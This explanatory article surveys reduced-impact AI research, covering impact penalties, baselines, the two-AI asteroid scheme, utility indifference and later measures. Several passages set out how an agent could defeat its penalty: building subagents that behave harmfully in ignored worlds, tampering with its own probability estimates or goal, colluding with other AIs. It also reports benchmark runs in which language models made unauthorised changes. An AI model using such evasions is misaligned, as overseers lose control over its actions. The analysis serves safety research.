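# Reduced-Impact AI and Its Subagents: Limiting Side Effects by Restricting the Variables in a Utility Function

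## What is a reduced-impact AI, and how could it be useful?

A reduced-impact AI, also called a low-impact AI, is a proposed AI that would carry out its task but otherwise leave the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched it on. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. It is a kind of fallback, because people may never be able to write down everything they care about in a form a machine can follow, but they may be able to make the machine change very little. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on the idea in 2015. He also worked on its obvious drawback, that people build AIs in order to change things.

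Work in this area usually describes an AI by its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The AI picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A side effect is a change the AI causes that isn't part of its task. An AI may also build a subagent, such as a robot or program that acts for it and whose goals it writes, and the subagent can cause side effects too.

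### Why limit impact at all?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts with orders someone might give an AI, such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account, or curing a person's cancer. A weak AI would carry these out more or less as intended, because the best it can do is improve a production line or test compounds. But if a very powerful AI's utility function counts only paperclips, turning the Earth's resources into paperclips scores higher than running a good factory, and sending machines to other planets for more metal scores higher still. Such an AI could also get rid of the spam by shutting down the internet, or the cancer by killing the patient. It could do any of this without being malicious or confused, because nothing in its utility function counts against these actions.

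*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible disruption. A more powerful machine would need a longer list, with rules against killing people, imprisoning them, and taking away their happiness or their sense of being free.

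Limiting impact in general would replace the list with a single requirement. This approach assumes that "large change" is easier to define than "bad change", and there is some reason to believe that it is. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, point out that people who disagree about whether an act is good can still agree that it is big. A measure of impact can also err on the side of caution, because overrating a harmless action makes the AI slightly less useful but hurts nobody.

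### The penalty and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the utility function of such an AI as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task goal, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's impact, and μ is a weight that sets how heavily impact counts against the task. The task goal needs a maximum value that the AI can easily get close to. Otherwise, the AI could offset the penalty for any amount of impact by making enough extra paperclips.

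For example, suppose u reaches its maximum of 1 when a hundred paperclips are certain, and μ is 100. Running a small machine in a workshop might give u = 0.95 and R = 0.001, for a total of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Seizing the world's metal supply would make the paperclips certain, so u = 1, but with R = 0.6 the total would be 1 − 60 = −59, so the AI would run the small machine instead.

An AI's impact must be measured against a baseline, and choosing one is harder than it looks. If the AI compares the present with the state in which it started, it will resist every change, including those caused by nature and other people. If it compares its plan with suddenly doing nothing, the baseline may itself be harmful. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box.

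Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline the world in which the AI never came on. To define this baseline while the AI is running, they send the switch-on signal down a wire that passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "Off" then has a small but real probability, so they can use conditional probabilities. P(V|off) is the probability of some state of affairs V given that the gas blocked the signal, and P(V|on) is its probability given that the signal got through. These probabilities do not depend on how likely the blocking is, so the designers can make it as rare as they like, as long as it remains possible. The penalty is meant to restrain the AI, but they also put the AI in a sealed box to stop people from seeing whether it is running, which would itself make the two cases differ.

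This baseline leaves some problems unsolved. If the signal failed, the designers would probably notice and try again, and the AI somehow has to leave their response out of its comparison. Naiff and Goel describe another problem, called offsetting. An agent that has already had a large effect can lower its penalty by undoing that effect, even if undoing it causes harm.

### How to measure a difference between worlds

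Any action an AI takes changes where atoms end up, and these differences compound until they affect everything. R therefore cannot compare the two worlds atom by atom, because every action would then count as having an enormous impact.

The main answer that Armstrong and Levinstein give is coarse-graining. They describe the world by a very large number of variables, millions or even billions, chosen to be as varied as possible: the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all of them count as the same. Let V be one complete list of values. The penalty is then the largest gap, over all such lists, between its probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off:

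R = max over V of |P(V|on) − P(V|off)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself and tries to keep the gap small, so nobody has to measure the variables. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables, and that getting around all of them at once becomes harder as their number grows. Variables tied too closely to the AI are unsuitable. Its own electricity consumption would immediately reveal that it was running, though a whole county's consumption might not.

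Because R compares probabilities, it adds little penalty for accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the meal tips the result. Nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would push the election, so the two probabilities stay close together and the penalty stays small.

Taken literally, the formula can miss a large impact that is spread over many possibilities. Suppose the variables divide the future into 1,000 possibilities, each with probability 0.001 when the AI is off. An AI that forces the world into one of them gets R = 0.999. An AI that rules out half of them and leaves the other 500 equally likely gets only R = 0.001, because each probability changes by just 0.001. With billions of variables, there are vastly more possibilities and the problem is far worse. Armstrong and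 Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and something like adding up all the differences seems necessary.

Choosing the variables also reintroduces human judgement. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that in a billion years the planets will be in noticeably different places. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. An impact measure that ignores what people care about can therefore get the importance of effects badly wrong.

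One alternative takes a large set of utility functions and measures how much the value of any of them depends on whether the AI is on. Another defines low impact as being undetectable, and measures how much data about the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell that the AI had been on. One could also compare the overall shape of the spread of possible futures with the AI on and with it off, since a powerful optimiser would probably make the spread much narrower. Later researchers mostly worked with relative reachability, which penalises an agent for cutting off states of the world it could otherwise have reached, and attainable utility, which penalises changes in its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

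### Safe and idle

If the penalty works, the AI may do nothing at all. The natural fix is to start with a penalty weight μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is safe. If doing nothing scores zero, a plan beats doing nothing when u is greater than μR, which means μ is less than u/R. As μ is lowered, the first plan worth carrying out is therefore the one with the highest ratio of benefit to impact. In the workshop example that ratio was 950, and the approach would work. But there may be no plan with such a high ratio, because even a modest action could have a large R. News that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the whole later development of AI.

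Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a modest plan has u = 0.5 and R = 0.9, while a drastic plan has u = 1 and R = 1. Their ratios of u to R are about 0.56 and 1. The AI does nothing while μ is above 1 and chooses the drastic plan once μ falls just below 1. No value of μ makes it choose the modest plan. The designers could lower μ through a million steps, see the AI do nothing at each one, and have no warning that the next step would trigger the drastic plan. Naiff and Goel add that the designers might not notice that they had left the safe range, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that they cannot.

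It would be better to keep the penalty strict and make an exception for the desired effect, which people can often describe much more clearly than all the effects they fear. The simplest exception covers the AI's output, a message O. If the AI is off, a device sends a random message, so any given O has some chance of appearing whether the AI is on or off. The penalty then compares P(V|on, O) with P(V|off, O). Because the message is the same in both cases, its consequences don't add to the penalty. The AI is still penalized for escaping from its box or quietly taking over factories.

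The AI is not penalized for the effects of its message, however, and a message from a very capable AI could have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the method blocks the other routes to influence but leaves the danger in the output. In a 2015 post, *high impact from low impact*, Armstrong wrote that a special output channel "feels like cheating".

A more careful exception makes the comparison depend on a later announcement, A. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, or a random selector picks one if the AI is off. The owners later announce A if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, so P(A|off) = 1/1000. The penalty now compares worlds in which the AI was on and A happened with worlds in which it was off and A happened. The AI can therefore raise the chance of A from one in a thousand to near certainty without being penalized for that increase,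 but the resulting world must otherwise resemble one in which the random selector happened to pick the best stock. If the AI's stock outperformed the others because the AI had ruined the other 999 companies, the world would fail this comparison.

The figure of 1/1000 matters because a lucky pick at those odds is not strange, so a world that resembles one where it happened should be fairly ordinary too. If A were almost impossible without the AI, the few worlds with the AI off and A true might be very odd, and resembling them would not be reassuring. The method can therefore only make likely what could have happened by chance anyway. It also matters that A is not the AI's goal, because an announcement is easy to fake. Armstrong and Levinstein trust it as a sign of success only in the world where there is no AI to fake it.

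### Impact measures in 2025 and 2026

Few people now seem to expect an impact penalty alone to make a powerful AI safe. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares on a small simulated board. The measures require someone to observe the state of the world, and an agent in an open-ended environment cannot observe it fully. This is a good objection, but it applies less directly to the 2015 version, where the AI only estimates its penalty. Even there, an outsider who cannot observe the world well enough cannot tell whether the AI is estimating its penalty honestly, and Armstrong and Levinstein already worried that an AI might alter the part of itself that computes the probabilities.

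*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a theoretical reply. Nayebi gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority, with low impact fourth, just above the task. He extends attainable utility to agents that see only part of the world by computing the penalty from what the agent believes. His theorems bound the chance of a safety violation even when the agent has learned its goals with some error. However, inaccurate beliefs can still make the penalty inaccurate.

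There has been more practical progress on the tuning problem. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use a penalty of nearly the old form, U − λΔ. Here Δ adds up how far several overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default, and λ sets the penalty's weight, as μ did. As the agent runs, they raise λ after a violation and lower it slightly after a safe step, and they prove that the long-run rate of violations settles at or below a target the user has chosen. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets. This improves on setting the weight by hand, but it depends on observing violations and continuing after them, so it offers little protection against an AI whose first violation is catastrophic.

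AI systems now cause side effects in everyday tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% made a change that the user had not authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first; without those tasks, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. The researchers judged each run against an explicit list of permitted changes. Writing such a list is feasible for a calendar, but a general impact measure was meant to make it unnecessary.

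The same trade-off appears in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where AI agents could do favours for one another, some of which damaged an absent team's work. Penalising the damage cut the rate of harm in the cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Instead of using the general measure, other developers sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) label 536 software tools this way, so that an agent must ask for approval before making the riskier calls.

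In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to get around the problem by dividing a large task between two AIs, each of which must have a reduced impact assuming the other is off. Each AI writes the goals of a robot that acts for it, using only variables that pass tests for naturalness and for limited dependence on whether the other AI is on. Armstrong hoped the robot's restraint would carry over to the real case, in which both AIs are on. He wrote at the time that he was not sure the idea was sound.

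## How could two reduced-impact AIs deflect an asteroid?

Armstrong's first version of the two-AI scheme, from April 2015, uses a laser and no robots. An asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and people could destroy it with the laser but don't know where to aim. A reduced-impact AI that knew where to aim would not tell them, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. In an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI*, a single AI could aim a moon-based laser at a comet, but only because its output channel was exempt from the impact penalty. In the new version, two AIs share the job and neither needs an exemption.

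Armstrong and Levinstein call the AIs Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob the y-coordinate. Each AI's task is to give its coordinate correctly, and each must have reduced impact, but only on the assumption that the other is off. In the April version, "off" meant that something scrambles the other AI's signal on its way to the laser. For each AI, X is the event that the other is on, and ¬X is the event that the other is off.

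### One AI's reasoning

If Alice were off, the laser would have the wrong x-coordinate and would miss whatever Bob did. Giving the correct y-coordinate would then change almost nothing, so Bob would receive almost no penalty and the full reward for the task. Bob therefore gives the correct y-coordinate, and Alice gives the correct x-coordinate for the same reason. Since both are in fact on, the laser gets both coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

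The penalty still applies to everything else Bob might do. Even with Alice off, Bob would change the world if it escaped from its box or hid a persuasive message in the digits of the coordinate, because people would read the digits either way. The exempt output channel offered no protection against such messages.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the laser has 1,000 possible settings in each direction, only one of which is right, and a coordinate is set at random if the AI responsible for it is off. Bob's task goal u is 1 if its coordinate is right and 0 if not. The penalty weight μ is 100, and R is the change Bob makes to the Earth's chance of survival. If Alice is off, the x-coordinate has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, so Bob's correct coordinate raises the Earth's chance from one in a million to one in 1,000, and R is about 0.001. If Alice is on, Bob's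 correct coordinate raises the chance from one in 1,000 to certainty, so R is 0.999.

| Bob's output | Score if Alice is off (¬X) | Score if Alice is on (X) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct y-coordinate | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 99.9 = −98.9 |
| Random y-coordinate | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Now suppose Bob thinks the chance that Alice is off is only one in a million. An ordinary reduced-impact AI would give nearly all the weight to the right-hand column and output a random number. Bob's goal counts only the worlds where Alice is off, so the correct coordinate is worth 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.0000009 and a random one is worth 0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001. The first value is 900 times the second, so Bob outputs the correct coordinate. If the chance were one in a billion, both values would shrink by the same factor and Bob would make the same choice.

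### Indifference instead of false belief

The designers could also try to make Bob believe that Alice is off. Armstrong thought this dangerous, partly because a false belief may not last. In his 2015 post *Utility vs Probability*, he showed how to get the same behaviour by changing the utility function instead of the beliefs.

Suppose an AI is choosing between two actions, α and ω, and cannot affect whether X happens. Let G(X) be the expected utility it gains by choosing α instead of ω if X is true, and G(¬X) the gain if X is false. Its overall gain from choosing α is then

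P(X) × G(X) + P(¬X) × G(¬X)

If the designers double the odds of X in the AI's beliefs, the first term doubles relative to the second. (The probabilities must then be divided by a constant so that they still add up to 1, but the constant is the same for both actions.) If they leave the odds alone and double every utility in the worlds where X is true, the first term also doubles relative to the second, so the AI makes the same choices in either case.

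Multiplying by zero instead of two removes the first term. The AI then acts as if ¬X were certain, although it still believes that X has a probability of 0.999999. The AI calculates the penalty R from its own probabilities, so the designers have to build the condition ¬X into R separately. Bob then compares P(V|on, ¬X) with P(V|off, ¬X), where "on" and "off" refer to Bob itself.

Armstrong (2010) had already explored this kind of indifference in *Utility indifference*, which imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person, but an AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to. Armstrong (2017) later argued that this indifference would persist even in an agent much more capable than the people controlling it.

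The asteroid scheme does not depend on tricking the AI. Bob can know that Alice is on and that the laser will almost certainly hit, and it will still give the right coordinate, because its goal gives those facts no weight. Several readers thought the scheme was an attempt to outsmart the AI. One sarcastically congratulated Armstrong on having done so, and added that a real AI would suspect a trick and give the wrong coordinate.

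Another reader asked why anyone would use two coordinates if they could already make an AI act on a false assumption. Armstrong replied that "deflect the meteor without undue impact" is hard to define, whereas reduced impact seems easier to define and a false belief easier still. Combining the two easier concepts gets the result without defining the hard one. This seems to me a good reason for the split, if reduced impact really is easier to define.

 

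It is less clear that changing the utilities is safer than changing the beliefs. A reader of *Utility vs Probability* asked for a case where the two would lead to different behaviour, and Armstrong could not give one. He said his proposal "felt safer" because all the proposals he had heard for false beliefs seemed to fail. He then suggested that changing one probability means adjusting every related probability to match, while a change to the utilities is automatically consistent. The reader answered that raising the probability of every world where X is true is also consistent, and is equivalent to Armstrong's own procedure. The reader was right about behaviour, but the utility version gives the AI accurate beliefs, which designers can check and use.

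### The world without the other AI

Bob's good behaviour depends on what the world would be like with Alice off, and that world may be odd. One reader pointed out that people might then get the x-coordinate some other way. In the example above, Bob would still give the correct answer if there were a one in 1,000 chance that the laser had the right x-coordinate. At one in 100, the penalty would reach 1 and cancel the whole reward, so Bob would no longer give it.

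People would also react to the failure. Armstrong describes this problem in *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, for an AI whose designers want to be able to change its goals. The AI is indifferent between a world where the change works and one where it fails, but in the second world people would panic, try again and attempt to shut the AI down. With an asteroid on its way, people would certainly try to repair Alice's signal, so the scrambling would have to happen too late for anyone to fix it.

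A more serious problem is that the asteroid hits the Earth in nearly all the worlds that Bob's goal counts. A reader imagined an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and sells only to people who would not withdraw their money before the impact. The AI incurs little penalty for this because, with Alice off, the asteroid arrives before the scheme collapses. But if Alice is on, the Earth survives and the investors lose their savings. The penalty would also largely miss any other harm that appears only after the impact date, and the greater the disaster the two AIs prevent, the more of these later harms it would miss.

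Bob must also be unable to affect whether Alice is on. If Bob's utility is 0 whenever Alice is on and 0.9 when Alice is off, Bob could raise its expected utility from 0.0000009 to 0.9 by switching Alice off. Armstrong proposes adding a constant to the utility in the worlds where X is true, so that the AI expects the same utility from X as from ¬X. But calculating the constant requires the AI's own probability estimates, so the designers cannot do it from outside. The AI can also stop being indifferent as events unfold. For example, it might not care how a coin lands until somebody it dislikes bets on heads. It is simpler to ensure that neither AI can affect the scrambling, which is more plausible if they only output numbers.

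### Many small impacts

Just as two low-impact AIs can together deflect an asteroid, many of them might together cause a catastrophe, even if none has a large impact alone. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this risk themselves and propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output.

This works well against deliberate cooperation. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* warned that AIs working on separate parts of a problem could collude by choosing their outputs as if they were a single AI. Suppose a hundred AIs could seize a power grid if each altered one harmless-looking setting. An AI whose goal counts only the worlds where the other ninety-nine are off gains nothing by altering its setting, because the plan fails in those worlds.

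Making the AIs indifferent to each other does not prevent impacts that add up without a plan. If a thousand AIs each draw 0.1% of a reservoir for cooling, each has a small impact assuming the others are off, but together they empty it. Indifference may make this worse, since no AI takes account of what the others are drawing. The asteroid scheme relies on the same gap, because neither AI is penalized for the combined effect of the two coordinates.

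Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch because it deals with one known problem without ruling out others, and they would prefer a proof. They point out that people who keep patching a design stop when they cannot think of more reasons it is unsafe, which may be well before it is safe. A reader of *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* considered deliberately letting effects accumulate across a series of AIs that each make a wanted event slightly more likely. Ten AIs that each doubled its probability could raise it about a thousandfold. But the reader could not see how to stop the series from doing the same for a harmful event.

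### Splitting a yes-or-no question

Unlike most problems, aiming can be divided into two coordinates that are each useless alone. A yes-or-no question seems especially hard to divide this way because its answer is a single bit, and two AIs that each supply less than a bit of information about it cannot reliably answer it together.

A reader of the April post found a way round this. The method pairs Q, the yes-or-no question people care about, with H, a second yes-or-no question whose answer has no consequences. The AIs can answer H reliably but people cannot, and both answers are equally likely. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the first AI outputs 1 if the answers to Q and H differ and 0 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two answers. The second AI outputs the answer to H. People then apply XOR to the two outputs, which cancels H and leaves the answer to Q.

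| Answer to Q | Answer to H | First AI's output | Second AI's output | XOR of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each AI acts as if the other's output were a coin flip. The combined result would then be a coin flip too, whatever the AI outputs, so a truthful output would have almost no impact.

The method works only if people think both answers to H are equally likely. Suppose they think this about Q but are 90% sure that the answer to H is yes. If the first AI outputs 1, they can be 90% sure that the answer to Q is no. That output alone gives them about 0.53 of the one bit needed to answer Q, and the AI will count the consequences as impact. The same problem arises if people learn to solve H.

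In principle, people could build a longer answer one bit at a time, asking a new hard question for each bit. But this would weaken the protection against hidden messages. A persuasive message split this way would look like noise under the assumption that the other AI is off, so neither AI would be penalized for it. Safety would then depend on the task goal specifying the right answer.

### Is the split needed at all?

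In a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, questioned the example on other grounds. If people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe oracle, an AI that only answers mathematical questions. If they don't, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and "correct x-coordinate" becomes a goal about the real world that it might meet in an unintended way. For instance, an AI that scores well when its coordinate matches the target might disturb the laser's sensors so that they report a match.

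Another reader replied that the scenario was meant to show an interesting way for two uncoordinated AIs to minimise their impact, not a way to deflect asteroids. This is a fair answer to the point about the oracle, since the example doesn't have to be the best way to aim a laser. But the point about unintended mechanisms still applies to any task that people cannot model formally, and they would need such a scheme most for those tasks. The impact penalty might prevent some of these mechanisms, but a small interference with a sensor could change very little in the worlds where the other AI is off.

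## Why does the scheme fail when an AI can build another agent?

In the asteroid example, Alice and Bob only output numbers. The scheme fails if either of them can build a robot, a flaw Armstrong himself pointed out. Bob's task is to get the right y-coordinate to the laser, and Bob could do this by building a robot to deliver it. The robot could deliver the right coordinate if Alice is off and do something else entirely if Alice is on. Bob's goal counts only the worlds where Alice is off, so it gives no weight to what the robot does when Alice is on, however harmful.

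In the earlier example, the correct coordinate was worth 0.9 to Bob if Alice was off. Bob therefore assigns the same value, 0.9, to a robot that delivers the coordinate and always behaves well as to one that delivers it if Alice is off but seizes the power grid if Alice is on. Bob is indifferent between them, so a trivial difference could decide which one it builds. If safeguards for the case where Alice is on made the robot slightly slower or less reliable, Bob would leave them out. Alice is almost certainly on, so people would get the behaviour that Bob's goal ignores.

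Armstrong's proposed remedy relies on the goal's guarantee that the robot will have reduced impact if Alice is off, since Bob's penalty covers whatever the robot does in that case. Bob can't predict every situation the robot will meet, so it will probably make the robot cautious in general. If the robot behaves the same way whether Alice is on or off, that caution should carry over to the real case, where Alice is on.

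Armstrong suggested getting this sameness by adding a third part to Bob's utility function, alongside the task and the penalty. It involves a hypothetical superintelligent judge that reads everything Bob outputs, including the robot's program. The judge knows that Bob's goal ignores worlds where some event happens, but doesn't know which event. Bob loses utility if the judge could work out that the event is Alice being on. A program containing the instruction "if Alice is on" would reveal this, and so would one that checked for some side effect of Alice's activity.

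This would catch crude versions of the trick, but Armstrong said the idea still had problems. The judge could miss a robot told to start building factories a month after the impact date, because its program need not mention Alice, and Bob's penalty largely misses such late harms too. The test might also reject a good robot, because if a machine supplies only a y-coordinate, the judge could infer that something else supplies the x-coordinate. Bob would also have to estimate honestly what a judge cleverer than itself could deduce.

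### Robots that notice each other

The scheme also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around. Suppose Bob arrives at the laser and sees Alice entering the x-coordinate. Bob must still act as if Alice were off, so it needs another explanation for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the explanations to become complicated and the robots' behaviour to become "undefined". The robots would probably stop acting like reduced-impact laser aimers.

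Suppose that, with Alice off, there is a one in a billion chance that somebody has built a convincing fake Alice, and a one in 100 million chance that a camera fault would produce the same picture. Given the picture and that Alice is off, the chance of a camera fault is about 91%. Bob would therefore act as if its camera were broken, for example by stopping for repairs. If a fake were the likelier explanation, Bob might try to disable the impostor instead. Bob's behaviour now depends on tiny probabilities that nobody had reason to estimate carefully. If the picture were impossible with Alice off, the probability of each explanation would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

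An AI in a sealed box avoids this problem because it never sees the other AI. Armstrong and Levinstein considered leaving the AI in its box and having it program a subagent that would go out and aim the laser. The AI would work out general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for the case where the other AI is off, and the subagent would apply them in the real case. This design would depend on the AI building a subagent, which is what made the simpler version fail.

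### Why not ban subagents?

Designers could instead forbid the AI to build subagents, but they would have to define "subagent". In his 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong compares a robot that can only go straight ahead with a rolling boulder. Neither can turn aside, the boulder because of its momentum and the robot because of its program, so it is hard to say why only one is an agent. A ban on everything the AI sets in motion would forbid most useful work, while a ban on machines with goals and plans would allow a brainless machine that did the same damage. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI could also persuade a human to act for it, without building anything.

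Limits on the AI itself don't help, because the AI has no reason to extend them to what it builds. An AI ordered to stay in one building and use one computer could build a robot that leaves the building and rents a thousand computers, and the AI would still have followed its orders. Its designers could extend the orders to anything the AI builds, but then they would again need to define what counts as a thing the AI built and what counts as that thing's own action.

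### A penalty the AI might remove

A penalty on total impact seems to avoid this difficulty because it compares whole worlds, which include the effects of anything the AI builds. Armstrong and Levinstein give a version of this argument for self-modification, in which an AI committed to low impact should make sure that its future copies are too. They are not fully reassured, because the AI calculates the penalty R from its own probability estimates. If a careless programmer defines those estimates as the output of a particular piece of hardware, the AI can lower its penalty by altering the hardware. If R's definition leaves room for it, the AI might also alter how it processes information before it makes the estimates.

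A deeper problem is that R is not a utility function. It depends not just on the outcome but also on the AI's probabilities, which change as the AI learns. Armstrong and Levinstein follow the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in thinking that an agent will try to change any of its goals that isn't a utility function.

For example, suppose a company is about to build a factory in either the north or the south, and without the AI each is equally likely. The AI's task is to get the factory built near a mineral deposit, which is also equally likely to be in the north or the south. A survey tomorrow will show which. The penalty's variables include the factory's location but not the deposit's. The AI plans to wait for the survey and then steer the company to the region with the deposit.

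| | Chance of a northern factory, AI on | Chance of a northern factory, AI off | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, before the survey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tomorrow, if the deposit is in the north | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plan carries no penalty today, but tomorrow, with a penalty weight of 100, the penalty will be 50 and the AI will abandon the plan. The AI therefore has a reason today to stop itself from recalculating the penalty tomorrow. It could rewrite its own goal, or build a robot that has no penalty and will carry out the plan.

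Utility functions can also be unstable. Armstrong and Levinstein note that adding an unstable one to a stable one gives an unstable result, although they think nearly all the utility functions people would naturally write down are stable. There is some encouraging evidence for building safeguards into a utility function. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, models agents that can reason about preserving their utility functions, and adds a safety layer that lets authorised people change the agents' goals. The agents have an incentive to protect the key parts of that layer, though Holtman's proofs exclude worlds with hostile forces strong enough to break it. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that low impact could eventually be expressed as a utility function too, but they did not have one.

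### How a subagent cancels a penalty

In 2020 Armstrong showed that the asteroid scheme's problem with subagents also affects the two main later impact measures, attainable utility preservation and relative reachability.

The formula for attainable utility preservation comes from Alex Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the agent could expect on goal i, one of a range of other goals, if it took action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for the action is

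Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

These other goals serve only to measure the agent's power, so the agent doesn't have to care about them. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much less able the agent is to reach each possible state of the world than it would be in a baseline world. It averages these losses and ignores any gains.

Armstrong's clearest example is in *Appendix*, a post from the same series. A robot stands in a long corridor and gets a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the far end. The corridor has alcoves with teleporters, and a robot that reaches any of them can teleport anywhere from then on, which in this small world amounts to becoming very powerful. There is also a red button that nobody can reach without teleporting. The penalty measures how well the robot could pursue the goal of standing on the red button.

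Suppose each turn of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and would need one more turn to teleport, so its score on the red-button goal is 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer would raise the score to 0.9² = 0.81, a change of 0.081. With a penalty weight of 100, that move would be penalized by 8.1, far more than the blue button is worth. Moving further away would also change the score and bring too large a penalty, so the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far the penalty works, because the robot reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport.

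Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts. It stays two moves from the teleporter while it works, and its quickest route to the red button doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. It can program the second robot to wait for a couple of turns, so that switching it on doesn't change the score either. From then on, the first robot does nothing. The penalty compares its actions with doing nothing, so it is now always zero. The second robot walks to the teleporter, can then go anywhere, and presses the blue button. If the first robot itself has to be on the button, the second can carry it there.

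If the walk down the corridor takes 40 turns, the reward is worth 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. If building the second robot takes 10 turns and the second robot reaches the button in 3 more, the reward is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. The first robot therefore does much better by building the kind of powerful machine that the penalty was meant to prevent.

Designers could compare the robot's situation with a world in which it had never acted, so that doing nothing later would no longer bring the penalty to zero. This makes the trick harder but doesn't prevent it. The second robot can dismantle the first, which removes its power, while promising to teleport it to the red button after a suitable delay if it asks. The first robot never asks, but because it could, its score stays at the required level.

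The loophole exists because the penalty measures what the first robot could achieve, and the second robot's abilities count only as far as the first can use them. To exploit it, the first robot must give up some control over the second. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go to the red button!", the first robot's own score would rise as the second gained power. One reader of the 2020 analysis summarized the method as building a subagent slightly worse than yourself at the goal the penalty measures, and setting it loose.

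The stricter baseline still partly constrains the subagent. In one of Armstrong's grids, the red button lies in the short passage to the blue one. If the subagent took that passage, it would seem to be on its way to press the red button, which would raise the first robot's expected score and trigger the penalty, so it has to go the long way round. The subagent has still escaped the limit on what it could do, and the remaining limit on its actual behavior is weaker.

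An agent can also evade the penalty without building a separate robot, by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk past a red button without its measured power increasing, because it can never step onto the button. In Armstrong's extreme case, the subagent is a machine built around the original agent, and is much the same agent with fewer restrictions. The outer machine is committed to obeying the inner one in circumstances that will never arise, and is otherwise free to become as powerful as it can.

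### Which measures hold up?

Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility preservation much more than that of relative reachability. Attainable utility preservation is supposed to keep an agent from gaining power, but a subagent can gain power for it, making the agent stronger than its penalty allows. Relative reachability is supposed to make the agent keep its options open, and subagents don't let the agent become weaker than its penalty allows.

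Another grid shows why the limit on losing power still works when the agent can build a subagent. The agent has only one pair of legs, and the subagent can't move unless the agent gives them up. Without legs, the agent can no longer reach the red button, so it is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the subagent under its orders, but then it has kept its power, as the limit requires.

This verdict concerns each measure's intended purpose, although formally either kind could penalise gains, losses or both. Naiff and Goel also caution that relative reachability may still fail if a subagent makes the agent powerful enough, because a very powerful agent can do something drastic and still be able to reach as many states as before.

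Measures that don't refer to any particular agent avoid the loophole. Armstrong and Levinstein's 2015 measure has this advantage. It uses billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and a change in one counts the same whether the AI or its robot caused it. The asteroid scheme loses much of this advantage because each AI ignores what its robot does in the worlds where the other AI is on.

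Replying to *Appendix*, Turner accepted that the problem was real and called it "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He thought it should be possible to solve it by defining an agent's own power cleanly enough. He compared the problem to a flaw in the design of a reward system, which is easier to fix than a failure to specify human values.

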